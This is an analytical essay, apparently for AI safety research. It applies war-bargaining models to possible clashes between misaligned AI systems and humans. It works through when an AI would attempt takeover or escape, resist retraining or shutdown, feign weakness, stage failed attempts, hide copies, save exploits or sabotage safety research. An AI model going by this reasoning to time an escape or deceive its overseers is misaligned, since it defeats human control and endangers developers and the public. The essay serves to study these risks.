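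- how bad a failed attempt would be for it

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting takeover, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, assumes that takeover would be very easy and possible in many ways. The system would then hardly need to consider failure and could probably find a route that avoids whatever it objects to, so even a slight preference for control would be enough. If takeover is hard, all five factors matter. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip again and again, but a month-long campaign away from home would not be worth it.

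The framework also applies to smaller bids for power, such as escaping from a company's servers or resisting a shutdown. It gives weak systems a reason to avoid clashes, because they would probably fail. But the value of the best alternative depends on what would happen to the system if it waited, and for some systems waiting may be a poor option.

### A rule for acting now or waiting

A simple rule makes this comparison exact. It is an inference from these arguments, and it does not come from a published model. Let victory be worth 1 to the AI system and defeat be worth 0. If the system acts now, its expected payoff is its current chance of winning. If it waits, it survives unchanged until later with probability s, and then wins with probability p. If it does not survive, because humans have retrained or replaced it, it still gets g, the value it expects from its successors. The system acts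 now if

chance of winning now > s·p + (1 − s)·g

The right-hand side is the threshold. With p at 0.9, its value depends on s and g as follows:

| | g = 0 | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.87 | 0.885 |
| s = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| s = 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.33 | 0.615 |

A system that is almost sure to survive unchanged waits until it is almost sure to win, whatever it thinks of its successors. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. A system with a 5% chance of surviving unchanged and no hope for its successors attempts a takeover once its chance of winning passes 5%. If it values its successors' prospects at 0.3, it waits for a chance of about 33%, even though it still expects humans to replace it.

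Waiting makes sense only if the AI system expects to become stronger. In Saklakov's model, where delay cannot improve the odds, the system either seizes control at once or never does. The treacherous turn depends on the chance of winning after waiting being well above the current chance.

### Why a system might act early

The strongest reason to expect early attempts is that companies keep changing and replacing their models. The forum post *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover*, written when GPT-5 was still hypothetical, describes that model at the end of its main training. The model has goals and understands its situation, but cannot reliably take over. It expects further training to change its goals, suspects a competitor's model will soon appear, and can't be sure it is the first system of its kind. The post concludes that the model would do best to attempt a takeover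 even if success was very unlikely.

A model that knew it was being tested might still make the attempt, because humans might never release the version they were testing. The attempt would not have to involve force. The model might warn its developers that the next model could kill them and urge them to stop training. The warning could be true without being the model's whole reason for giving it.

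According to the post, slowing down development might have a drawback, because each system would have longer to plan. In the rule, a longer gap between models raises s. There would be fewer desperate early attempts, and any later ones would be better prepared.

Rival AI systems can have a similar effect. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), considers two systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each may therefore act while its chances are slim, if it thinks waiting would make them worse. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of escaping retraining, but there is a 60% chance that a rival will win in the meantime. Its s is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and with p at 0.9 and g at 0, its threshold falls from 0.45 to 0.18. In a scenario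 Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many poorly controlled systems attack despite expecting to fail, and do catastrophic damage before humans contain them.

One attempt could also set off others. Carlsmith suggests that one AI system's visible bid for power may change the incentives of the rest, for instance because the first system's capture would weaken their position. Suppose a system with s = 0.5 and g = 0 has a 20% chance of winning now. Its threshold is 0.45, so it waits. If another system's failed escape then leads humans to plan a general retraining, s might drop to 0.1 and the threshold to 0.09, and the system would act. A small clash could therefore lead to more clashes, or to a combined struggle that humans could not contain even if they could have contained each system alone.

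The rule so far concerns bids for complete control, but a system facing replacement could instead try to escape, so that it survives long enough to attempt a takeover later. If its chance of winning after an escape would still be p, and it expects nothing from its successors, trying to escape is better than staying whenever the chance of escape is greater than s. For a system with p at 0.9 and s at 0.05, a 20% chance of escape is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, against 0.045 for staying. Even if the escape alerted humans and halved its later chance of winning, the attempt would be worth 0.09. By this reasoning, the first small clashes would more likely be escape attempts than takeover attempts. Sotala likewise notes that a system that turns on its creators may only be seeking independence, or protection from more powerful AIs.

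### What successors are worth to an AI system

The value of g is harder to judge than that of s. A system can accept losing if its successors would have similar goals. Bostrom describes an AI that is indifferent to its own end for this reason and might stage a malfunction to make engineers trust its successor. The post on "weak" AGI treats this as the main reason for an AI to lie low. A system might prefer a takeover by a successor with somewhat different goals to humans learning to control AI.

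*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives several reasons to think g would often be low. It considers misaligned systems that are too weak to have more than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Two misaligned systems whose goals arose partly at random would be unlikely to have the same goals, and developers could make this even less likely by changing the training data between generations. A system that tried to pass on its own goals would have to do so in secret, and its own developers had already failed to give an AI the goals they intended. A system that cared about itself in particular would gain nothing from a successor that cared about its own interests instead.

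Low values of s and g do not guarantee a clash, however. In Redwood Research's fictional scenario, a misaligned model automates software engineering at an AI company in March 2028. It finds several security holes in its data centre but sees no way to turn any of them into lasting control, so its chance of winning is below even a very low threshold under the rule. It never attempts a takeover, and its developers never discover that it is misaligned. A more capable model follows in December 2028 and eventually takes over.

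In the scenario, the model can also act without fighting, an option the rule omits. It quietly sabotages safety research, partly to stop humans from developing techniques that could expose it or change its goals. This sabotage raises s because it makes detection and retraining less likely. If successors are likely to share the model's goals, it also raises g.

### Overconfident and flawed systems

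A system may also act early by mistake. It would have to estimate its chance of winning a kind of conflict that had never happened, and most of Goldstein's reasons why humans would find this difficult apply to AI systems too. Suppose the true chance is 0.15 and a system acts only if its estimate is at least 0.45. Each system's estimate is independent and follows a normal distribution around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1. To act, a system would have to overestimate its chance by three standard deviations, which happens about once in 740 cases. The chance that at least one system acts is about 1% with ten such systems, 13% with a hundred, and 74% with a thousand. Humans would win that first clash 85% of the time.

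The calculation assumes that the systems make independent errors. A thousand copies of one model would probably make much the same error, so the number of different models matters more than the number of copies. A system able to pose a serious threat might also judge its chances better, which would reduce the spread of estimates just when a clash would be most informative.

Other systems might act early because they do not meet Carlsmith's conditions for rational power-seeking. For example, a system might abandon a plan halfway, or pursue a goal in one conversation and drop it in the next. The post on "weak" AGI suggests that a system with such unstable goals might have only the current conversation in which to act, so that s is close to zero. These attempts could be frequent, and humans would probably defeat them easily. They would show that AI systems sometimes turn against their operators,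 but would give little evidence of how well a system with stable goals would fight.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats defeat as worth 0, the same as replacement by successors the system does not value. In Carlsmith's framework, a failed attempt can be worse than that. If defeat were worth −0.1, a system with s = 0.05 and g = 0 would need about a 0.13 chance of winning instead of 0.045.

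It also assumes that a failed attempt destroys all the value the system expects from its successors. If the attempt had no effect on their prospects, the threshold for s = 0.05 and g = 0.3 would fall from 0.33 to about 0.04, because the system would get 0.3 from its successors even after losing. Successors therefore give a system a reason to wait only if its failure would harm their chances, for example by putting humans on their guard. Such a system has more reason to avoid a clash the more humans would learn from it.

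The rule also leaves out any compromise that humans might offer. Under the rule, a system with s = 0.05, g = 0 and a 10% chance of winning now would attack. If humans offered terms that it valued at 0.2, and it thought there was a 60% chance that they would keep their word, the offer would be worth 0.12 and the system would do better to accept. A weak system that expects replacement may therefore be both the most likely to start a small clash and the one that would accept the smallest concessions, provided that humans know it is misaligned and make an offer in time.

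### Which values would produce informative clashes

A small clash can happen and be useful only if the system's chance of winning is above its threshold but low enough that humans usually win. With s = 0.05 and g = 0, this range is wide, starting at about 5%. With s = 0.5 and g = 0, the system does not act until its chance is 45%, so even the first clash gives it a nearly even chance of winning control of the future. With s = 0.05 and g = 0.3, the system wins at least a third of its attempts. When s is near 1, there are no informative clashes unless a system makes a mistake.

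How much warning humans get also depends on the speed of progress. Suppose that the chance of winning rises over five generations of AI systems from 0.01 to 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. If every generation has a threshold of 0.045, the third is the first to act, and humans have a 90% chance of winning that clash. They then have one generation's warning before facing a 30% chance of defeat. If the threshold is 0.33 instead, the fifth generation is the first to act, and it has an 80% chance of winning. If progress jumps straight from 0.03 to 0.8, humans get no warning even with the lower threshold.

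Any small clashes that do occur are a biased sample. The systems that act early are the ones that expect humans to replace them, do not value their successors, or misjudge their chances, while patient systems stay hidden. A failed takeover attempt may therefore be better evidence of that system's prospects of survival than of how strong other systems are.

The absence of clashes is just as hard to interpret. Suppose humans think there is a 50% chance that a system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would have had an 80% chance of acting by now, seeing no clash lowers the estimate to about 17%. If it would have had only a 10% chance, seeing no clash lowers the estimate only to about 47%.

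Humans have some influence over these values. Replacing AIs frequently lowers s, and varying the training between generations lowers g, so either practice makes early attempts more likely. But early attempts could do great harm. Sotala argues that a system far too weak to take over the world might still be able to cause ten million deaths or more, and a clash on that scale would count as limited if both sides survived it.

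## The case that small clashes can mislead

Even if small clashes happen, they may make a settlement harder to reach. A strong side may lose on purpose. Accurate information about strength may lead one side to make an offer that the other refuses. People may also dismiss an event that should have alarmed them.

A small victory misled John Wilder, a Union commander in the American Civil War. In September 1862 a Confederate force attacked his roughly 1,200 infantry at Munfordville, Kentucky, and was defeated with heavy losses. A Confederate army of about 24,000 then arrived and demanded surrender. Wilder cited his earlier success as a reason to refuse. Lindsey (2015) recounts in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that a Confederate general let Wilder ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered. The first clash had shown him the strength of that day's attackers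 but not of the army behind them, which he learned from the inspection without another fight.

### Why a strong side might look weak

Slantchev's model of convergence does not allow a side to lose on purpose, but he took up deception in a later article on the Korean War and similar crises, *Feigning Weakness* (2010). In late November 1950, American commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, and they defeated the UN offensive. Schelling had found the secrecy hard to explain, since an open show of force might have stopped the UN advance. Slantchev argued that such a show of force would also have exposed the troops to American air power and deprived China of surprise.

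When his model is applied to AI, the AI side is the one that knows its own strength. It makes a demand, and if humans refuse, there is war. Humans can prepare before fighting, but preparation uses resources and is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. A weak AI side makes a modest demand. A strong one sometimes makes a large demand, which reveals its strength, and sometimes makes the modest one instead. The modest demand gets it worse terms if humans accept, but lets it fight an unprepared opponent if they refuse. If a strong side would rather fight even a prepared opponent than get the modest terms, it makes the modest demand to draw a refusal, and this helps only if humans might refuse.

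Humans prepare if they think the AI side is strong with a probability above

t = (k − w) / (s − w),

where k is the cost of preparing, and w and s are the amounts by which preparing would lower the chance of victory of a weak and a strong AI side. If humans start with a belief q that the AI side is strong, and q is above t, a strong side copies the modest demand with probability

f = (1 − q)t / (q(1 − t)).

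With k = 0.1, w = 0.05 and s = 0.2, t is 1/3. If q is 0.5, a strong side copies the weak side's modest demand half the time. Humans who receive a modest demand then believe there is a 1/3 chance that they face a strong side, which is just low enough that they don't prepare.

In this model, feints become rarer as the advantage from a successful one grows. If surprise became more valuable, so that s was 0.3, humans would prepare when they saw only a 0.2 chance that the other side was strong, and a strong side would copy the modest demand only a quarter of the time. Lindsey adds that if a strong side could prove its strength without any loss to itself, as the Confederates did for Wilder, it would always do so in Slantchev's model and the risk of war would disappear.

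That reply fails if proving strength also shows the opponent how to resist it. In Lindsey's own model, one side knows how good its less obvious plan of attack is, and the other defends best if it guesses which plan the attacker will use. Both strong and weak sides may then keep quiet even when proving the truth would use no resources, because an informed opponent would choose a better defence. War can also follow when one side overrates the other and guards against attacks the other could never make. In 1943 the Allies drew German forces away from Sicily, their real target, by tricking the Germans into expecting an invasion of Greece that the Allies had no realistic plan to carry out.

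Lindsey's argument fits AI well, because many methods of attack on computer systems stop working once defenders know about them. If an AI system used its best software vulnerability in a minor escape, its operators could fix the flaw, so the system would do better to use a second-best method and save the best for a decisive conflict. A limited clash would then show humans only the least the system could do. In a related result, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) found in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* that even states that begin with no secrets have reasons to keep each other guessing about how much they have armed, although this creates a risk of war.

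### Losing on purpose

In Slantchev's model the feint is a modest demand, but an AI system might also lose a clash on purpose. *Repeated Contests with Asymmetric Information* (Münster 2009) models something closer to this. Its contestants meet repeatedly and can observe each other's effort, and able ones sometimes hold back in an early round so that their opponents will underestimate them.

The worked example from the case for small clashes shows why an AI side could be tempted to lose on purpose. A strong AI side gets 0.5 whether it wins the clash and accepts a generous offer, or loses the clash, refuses a low offer and fights. Suppose that humans relax after winning a clash, so that a strong AI side's chance of winning a decisive conflict rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Losing on purpose is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, more than it gets from either honest result. If every strong AI side did this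 and humans suspected nothing, the risk of decisive conflict would rise from 0.15 back to 0.5, its level without a clash. Humans would get 0.49 on average, compared with 0.60 without a clash.

Humans who suspected that a strong side might lose on purpose would be harder to fool, but they would also learn less from a clash. If they knew that every strong side lost on purpose, they would put the chance that a defeated side was strong at 0.59, whereas a genuine defeat would have lowered it to 0.3.

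An AI system might also want humans to draw a conclusion that has nothing to do with its strength. If it understands an experiment and knows how the experimenters will respond to each result, it can produce the result that leads to the response it wants. Some people concerned with AI safety fear that a system could stage a failed takeover attempt for this purpose. In one version, a system behaves dangerously until its developers add a certain instruction, and then stops. The developers conclude that the instruction works and rely on it for a more capable model, which ignores it. In another, a system that already has copies of itself on outside servers stages an attempt and lets humans defeat it. Alarmed, they pause other AI projects, which gives the hidden copies more time and fewer rivals.

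The main reply is that a lost clash harms the side that stages it. In the example above, the gain from losing on purpose disappears if a defeat carries more than a one-in-six chance that humans will delete or retrain the system, leaving it with nothing. A staged takeover attempt also reveals that the system is hostile, and the previous section treated humans' ignorance of this as the system's main protection. A system that could have passed as loyal would rarely gain by revealing a dispute in order to look weak.

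Faking weakness is harder over a series of clashes than in one. If each defeat carries a 5% chance of deletion or retraining, a strong side in the example still gains by staging three defeats, but not four. The record could also look suspicious, because a weak side would lose ten clashes in a row only about 3% of the time. To avoid suspicion, a strong side would have to win as often as a weak one would.

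A clash also gives some information when the deception is only partial. In the model from Kubitz's *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* (2023), contestants of different ability sometimes produce the same output in the first of two contests, so the result only partly reveals their ability. Still, a higher output never lowers the others' estimate of a contestant's ability.

These replies are weakest against the system with hidden copies. If humans delete the instance that staged the attempt, the copies lose little, so the threat of deletion that deters other systems hardly deters this one. How much humans can trust an apparent victory therefore depends partly on whether they can confirm that no copies escaped beforehand.

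### When accurate news makes war more likely

A clash can raise the risk of war even if both sides fight honestly and interpret the result correctly. In the worked example, when humans started with q at 0.7, a clash raised the risk from zero to 0.21 because they switched from the generous offer to the low one if the AI lost.

Humans would still want the clash because it raises their average payoff from 0.50 to 0.54, as they stop conceding too much to some weak AI sides. A weak AI side's payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.22, and a strong one's stays at 0.50. Without a clash, peace was secure because humans were too worried to bargain hard. Better information makes them bolder, and they accept some risk of war in return for better terms.

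Fey (2015) showed in *Learning to Fight* that the effect does not depend on having only two types of opponent. In his model, one side thinks every probability of winning between 0 and 1 is equally likely, while the other side knows the true probability. The two sides first fight a skirmish, which the uninformed side wins with the same probability as it would win the war. The uninformed side then makes a single final offer.

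If humans are the uninformed side and war costs each side 0.1, Fey's formulas give a risk of war of 0.80 without a skirmish. The risk is 0.84 after humans lose one and 0.67 after they win one. The two results are equally likely beforehand, so a skirmish lowers the average risk to about 0.76, even though a human loss raises it.

After a defeat, humans sensibly cut their demand from 0.9 of the stake to 0.7. But they also correctly conclude that a strong opponent is more likely, and the smaller demand is still too much for most of the strong opponents they now expect. War therefore becomes more likely even though humans are less uncertain, with the variance of their estimates falling from 1/12 to 1/18. In the worked example, by contrast, war becomes more likely after humans win. In both cases, the risk depends on whether humans adjust their demand as much as their estimate of the opponent's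 strength.

In Fey's model, a defeat raises the risk of war whenever the two sides' combined cost of war is less than a quarter of the stake. More skirmishes do not necessarily remove the problem. For any number k of skirmishes, if the costs of war are low enough, the results will make war more likely with a probability of at least k/(k + 1), which is about 91% for ten skirmishes. This is a concern for AI because a system that cares greatly about the stake and little about damage to itself has a low cost of fighting.

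Fey also allowed each skirmish to weaken the loser. The effect remained, but over a narrower range of costs. Giving the uninformed side an extra chance to make an offer before the skirmish changed nothing, because that side then demands so much that every type of opponent refuses.

He replies that this effect disappears in the long run, since for any fixed cost of war, the risk goes to zero as the number of skirmishes grows. In the worked example, the risk also falls, but unevenly. Starting from q = 0.7, it is 0.21 after one clash, 0.06 after two, 0.15 after three and 0.03 after ten. The decline is uneven because humans make the low offer whenever the AI side has lost more clashes than it has won, and a single defeat can decide that when the number of clashes is odd. These figures leave out the chance that a clash escalates, which grows with the number of clashes.

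The other reply is that the harmful cases have to be weighed against the helpful ones. In the worked example, one clash affects the risk of decisive conflict as follows:

| Humans' starting belief that the AI side is strong (q) | Risk without a clash | Risk with one clash |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.46 | q | q |
| 0.46 to 0.67 | q | 0.3q |
| 0.67 to 0.82 | 0 | 0.3q |
| Above 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

If every starting belief were equally likely, a clash would lower the average risk from 0.22 to 0.18. This modest gain goes to humans who would otherwise have gambled on a low offer. Humans who are cautious enough to offer generous terms without a clash gain no safety from one. After a victory, they could avoid the extra risk by keeping the generous offer, but a lower offer would give them 0.60 on average instead of 0.50.

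### Clashes that only one side learns from

Fey assumes that the side making the offer learns from the skirmish. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the side receiving the offer learns privately about its own strength, for example through secret exercises, weapons tests or proxy conflicts. That side can spend resources to learn how strong it is, and the side making the offer cannot see whether it has done so.

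If neither side knows the receiver's strength, the proposer offers just enough to make the receiver indifferent between accepting and fighting. But an indifferent receiver has the most to gain from learning about its strength, since a little evidence either way would settle its choice. The proposer's best offer to an uninformed receiver therefore gives the receiver the strongest reason to seek that information.

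The risk of war is highest when the cost of learning is moderate. Suppose that war costs each side a quarter of the stake, and that the receiver's average payoff from war could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, with its strength affecting both its chance of victory and its own costs. If learning costs very little, the receiver always learns, and the formulas give a risk of war of 1/6. As the cost rises, the receiver learns less often, which lowers the risk of war, but the proposer also makes lower offers, which raises the risk by more. The risk climbs to almost 1/3. Once learning costs more than about 0.06 of the stake, the receiver stops learning and there is no war.

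An AI agent that broke into an outside network unnoticed would gain private information about its strength. Its operators would keep making decisions about its limits and replacement without knowing what it had learned. The model suggests that making such probes slightly harder could increase the danger, while making them much harder would remove it. But the model is simple and lets the receiver only accept or fight, so this is a weak reason to leave a network easy to probe.

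Private learning can also prevent war. When the receiver's strength is very uncertain and war would do little damage, the proposer may risk a low offer that an uninformed receiver would reject but one that has discovered its own weakness would accept. An AI system that tested its containment and found it stronger than expected might likewise accept limits that it would otherwise have resisted.

Public demonstrations seem safer. Tchaouchev (2025), cited by Gibilisco and colleagues, found that as cannon spread in the fifteenth century, uncertainty about how well they worked led to more conflict at first. Later demonstrations in battle reduced conflict by bringing states' beliefs closer together. For AI, this is a reason to favour clashes that both sides can observe, and not to keep every contained incident secret.

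### Failures that look harmless

The models assume that people correctly judge how likely a strong or a weak opponent would be to produce a given result. The writer Gwern doubts that they do so with AI. His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 threatened to kill users or report them to the police. People knew the chatbot could not carry out the threats, so they found them funny and made songs and jokes about them. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug and patched it.

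Gwern's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) argues from this case that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition does no terrible harm, so anyone who doubts the danger can call it a minor fault. A weak system's attempt to deceive or threaten people will look clumsy, much as a small child's threat to kill someone does. Adults can safely laugh at the child because nearly all children grow into normal adults, but nobody has similar reason to be confident about AI systems.

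Near misses can even make people feel safer. Gwern compares them with the false alarms of the Cold War, which some people take as proof that nuclear war was never likely. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of earlier faults that staff came to regard as normal because they did no immediate harm. This is called the normalization of deviance.

In the worked example, such a misreading could reverse what humans learn from a clash. Suppose a strong AI loses the clash 30% of the time and fails only at the last step of an escape 20% of the time, while a weak one loses 70% of the time but reaches the last step before failing only 5% of the time. Humans start with a probability of q = 0.5 that the AI is strong, then stop an escape at its last step. If they consider how far the attempt got, q rises to 0.8 and they make the generous offer. If they record only that containment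 worked, q falls to 0.3 and they make the low one. Incomplete records would have the same effect, even on people trying to be careful.

Public attention is also a poor guide to strength. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a forum post that calls for a halt to the development of more general AI, compares cyberattacks that did not depend on AI agents. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's control systems, but it led to fuel shortages and panic buying and drew in the White House. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid, one of which cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours in 2015, were more sophisticated, but few people outside the security community remember them. If people reacted to AI in the same way, they would learn less from a skilful escape that did not disrupt daily life than from a crude attack that did.

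According to the post, an event will produce an effective response only if it is sudden and unexpected, people blame AI for it, and it turns them against further development. People might not blame AI for a pandemic that someone created with its help, since even the origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled. A cyberattack might persuade governments to buy more AI for defence. The post concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an adequate response.

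These arguments set a higher bar than a settlement would need. Gwern and the forum post discuss whether an event would convince sceptics that AI is dangerous, or halt its development. Operators deciding what to offer an AI system need only revise their estimate of its strength, and a few specialists with good logs could do that even if the public didn't take the event seriously. Sydney's threats were also weak evidence of strength, so people were right not to fear that chatbot, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a later system making similar threats was equally harmless.

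Humans can also prepare for misreading a clash more easily than they can prepare for deception. *Preparing for a warning shot*, another forum post, argues that early writers on AI safety assumed too quickly that no meaningful warnings would come. It also argues that few people are planning for ambiguous warnings. Operators could write down in advance how far they expect a weak system to get in an escape attempt, and what they would change if one got further. After a near miss, they would then find it harder to call the result a success, because they would have to explain why their earlier estimate no longer applied.

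## The case that knowing who would win is not enough for peace

Even if small clashes happen, neither side fakes the result, and both reach the same correct estimate of who would win a decisive conflict, they may still fight. A settlement has to last, and a side that expects to become much stronger cannot easily promise to keep terms it accepted when it was weak. Evidence about present strength does not remove this commitment problem.

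### An example in which both sides know everything

Suppose that AI and humans divide a stake worth 1 in each of two periods, perhaps the lifetimes of two generations of AI systems. The AI side would win a decisive conflict with probability 0.2 in the first period and 0.8 in the second. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. Both sides know all of this.

For humans, fighting now could mean shutting down every copy of the system and destroying the means to build its successors. They would win the stake in both periods with probability 0.8, so war is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole stake of 1 in the first period. In the second period, the AI side could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves humans with at most 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to humans,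 which is less than war, so they fight.

A deal that gave humans 1.6 over the two periods and the AI side 0.4 would be better for both than war, which is worth only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the AI side. But even if the AI side took nothing in the first period, the deal would give it only 0.4 in the second, when it could get 0.7 by fighting. It would break the deal, and humans know this in advance.

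A limited clash in the first period could only confirm what both sides already know, so it would not remove humans' reason to fight. That reason would disappear if the AI side's later chance of winning were 0.6 or less, or if each side's losses from fighting were 0.2 or more.

The example assumes that humans cannot stop the AI side from growing without a war. This assumption fits states better than AI, because a state can rarely halt a rival's economy, while companies choose whether to train a stronger system. If humans could hold the AI side's chance of winning at 0.2, peace would be worth up to 1.7 to them. But a halt would require competing companies and governments to agree, and an AI side that wanted to grow might resist it as it would resist an attack. Goldstein raised a similar worry about off-switches.

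### Powell's condition for war

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of war. At any moment, the surplus that peace would save is the whole stake minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. Peace fails if the amount the rising side can secure grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next. In the example, the AI side can secure 0.3 now and 0.7 in the next period, a rise of 0.4. The two sides together can secure 1.8 out of a total of 2 by fighting now, so the surplus is only 0.2.

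Powell also considers a dispute with no end date, in which war destroys a fraction d of the stake. If both sides value the future almost as much as the present, the declining side fights whenever Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in its opponent's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, humans would fight to prevent any rise of more than 0.25 in the AI's chance of winning.

The same condition applies when there is an advantage to striking first. A side that talks gives its opponent the chance to attack first, which shifts power towards the opponent. An operator who confronts a misaligned system before isolating it gives the system time to copy itself elsewhere, and a system that reveals itself in order to negotiate gives the operator time to delete it. If war would again destroy a fifth of the stake, talks fail when a side's chance of winning is more than 0.25 higher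 if it attacks first than if its opponent does.

Some concessions also make the other side stronger. Powell builds on a model of Fearon's in which the side gaining power keeps demanding a little more, and the other side always gives way as long as each concession shifts power only slightly. War comes when a concession shifts power a lot, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. More computing time for an AI system might be a small concession, while permission to run on servers that its developers do not control could shift power a lot. Humans could therefore avoid war through a series of small concessions and still end up with little left.

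Peace may also be too expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship, although he apparently thought deterrence would work. Suppose humans have a stake worth 1 in each of 20 periods and could safely contain an AI side by spending a tenth of it each period. They would keep 18. If they had a 95% chance of winning a decisive conflict, fighting at once would be worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.1 = 18.9, so they would attack even though they could have contained the AI side.

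### When learning leads to war

Powell criticizes learning models for assuming that two fully informed sides would never fight. He thinks this does not fit the 1930s. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying Germany, and Britain fought when it became more certain about its opponent. Soon after Germany annexed Austria, a senior British official was still unsure whether the annexation was only a first step. Days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted land in the east.

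*Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) combines private information and shifting power in one model. In this model, fighting can prolong a war by resolving a side's uncertainty. A war can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer it lasts, and a side's aims grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will be unacceptably strong in the future. The model predicts that wars will follow the pattern of the pure learning models only when power is not shifting. Since AI systems are growing stronger, this is a serious problem for the case for small clashes.

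A change to the two-period example shows how this could happen. Suppose humans do not know whether the AI side's chance of winning will rise to 0.8 or only to 0.5. Peace is worth up to 1.3 to them in the first case and 1.6 in the second, while war now is worth 1.5, so they prefer peace as long as they put the chance of the larger rise below one third. They start at 25%, so they keep the peace. The AI side then tries to escape and fails, and investigators study how quickly it improved its methods during the attempt. They would see rapid improvement 70% of the time if the larger rise was coming and 30% of the time if it was not.

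If humans see the evidence, their estimate rises to about 44% and they attack. This happens 40% of the time, and without the clash there would have been no war. The humans contained the escape, read the evidence correctly, and were right to fight, given their payoffs.

### How such a war could end

Powell's account leaves unclear why a side that could not trust the other's promises before a war would trust them afterwards, unless the war had destroyed one side. Yet 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory, according to *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007).

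One explanation comes from a model in which both sides know everything and fight one battle at a time. Each side has a stock of resources, and they dispute a prize. In each period they can agree on how to divide it, and then each decides whether to attack without seeing the other's choice. A battle uses up resources on both sides and may cause one to collapse, in which case the other takes the whole prize. A side that attacks an unprepared opponent cannot collapse in that battle, so each side is tempted to break any truce.

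A truce holds only if an attacker would face a long enough war as punishment, and the wish for peace weakens this threat. If both sides know they will settle after one more battle, an attacker risks only that battle. Over time, fighting solves this problem by destroying resources, which leaves less for a surprise attack to win.

In one example, the prize is worth 12 and each side starts with 30. Each side loses 1 per battle, and each battle has an 18% chance of causing a collapse. The sides fight 12 battles and then settle. By then, a side that broke the truce would face seven more battles before the next chance of peace, and the total left to win has fallen from 72 to 48. If they divide it equally, each side ends up with 24, less than the 30 it would have kept by giving up the prize at the start. The settlement is also unlikely, since the chance that both sides survive 12 battles is 0.82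 to the power of 12, or about 9%.

In this model, neither side learns anything from battles. Battles bring peace only through the damage they do, and a failed AI escape does hardly any damage. The resources in dispute between AI and humans are also likely to grow, which in the model moves the two sides further from peace. This suggests that limited clashes would do little to solve this kind of commitment problem. But the model may be too narrow. Fearon pointed out in 2007 that it cannot explain wars in which learning seems to have helped bring about a settlement.

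### When humans are the side that cannot be trusted

In the two-period example, the AI side could not make binding commitments, but humans may have the same problem. The weak rebels in Fearon's 2007 model hold out because the government might cut its offer once they accept, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

The government cannot solve the problem by making a large payment at the start to compensate weak rebels for the later cut, because strong rebels would take the payment too and then go back to war. When both sides care enough about the future, no offer attracts only weak rebels. If the government could bind itself to keep its offers and make them quickly, there would be almost no fighting.

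Some governments in the model settle at once. They do so if they think the rebels are weak with a probability of no more than

ρσ / (λr),

where ρ is the rate at which the government discounts the future, σ is what fighting destroys each year, λ is the rate at which fighting would defeat a weak group, and r is what the rebels get each year while they fight. Suppose that humans discount the future at 5% a year, fighting destroys a fifth of the yearly stake, and the AI side gets a tenth of it while fighting. If a weak AI side would survive for two years on average, the threshold is 0.2, so humans make a generous offer only when they are at least 80% sure that the AI side is strong. If it would survive for ten years, the threshold is 1 and they make the offer immediately.

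An AI system risks more than rebels do by accepting an offer, because acceptance may reveal that it is misaligned as well as weak. Redwood Research notes that humans may also learn the system's secrets in a negotiation, and that the system forgets the negotiation by default.

### How soon evidence of strength goes out of date

A clash shows how strong an AI side was on one day, and how long that information stays useful depends on the pace of AI progress. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both results that month in *Astra 6.2's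 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Although test scores don't measure the chance of winning a conflict, the eight months from March to November are short compared with the wars in the learning models. In the example based on Fearon and Jin's formula, humans needed about 1.1 years of conflict before they would make a generous offer.

The worked example of a single clash shows how its result becomes less informative with new AI generations. After the clash, humans put the chance that the AI side is strong at 0.7 if it won and 0.3 if it lost, and they make the generous offer when this chance is above 2/3. If a weak AI side has a 50% chance of becoming strong with each new generation, the two estimates rise to 0.85 and 0.65 after one generation and to about 0.93 and 0.83 after two. Both are then above 2/3, so humans make the generous offer whoever won the clash.

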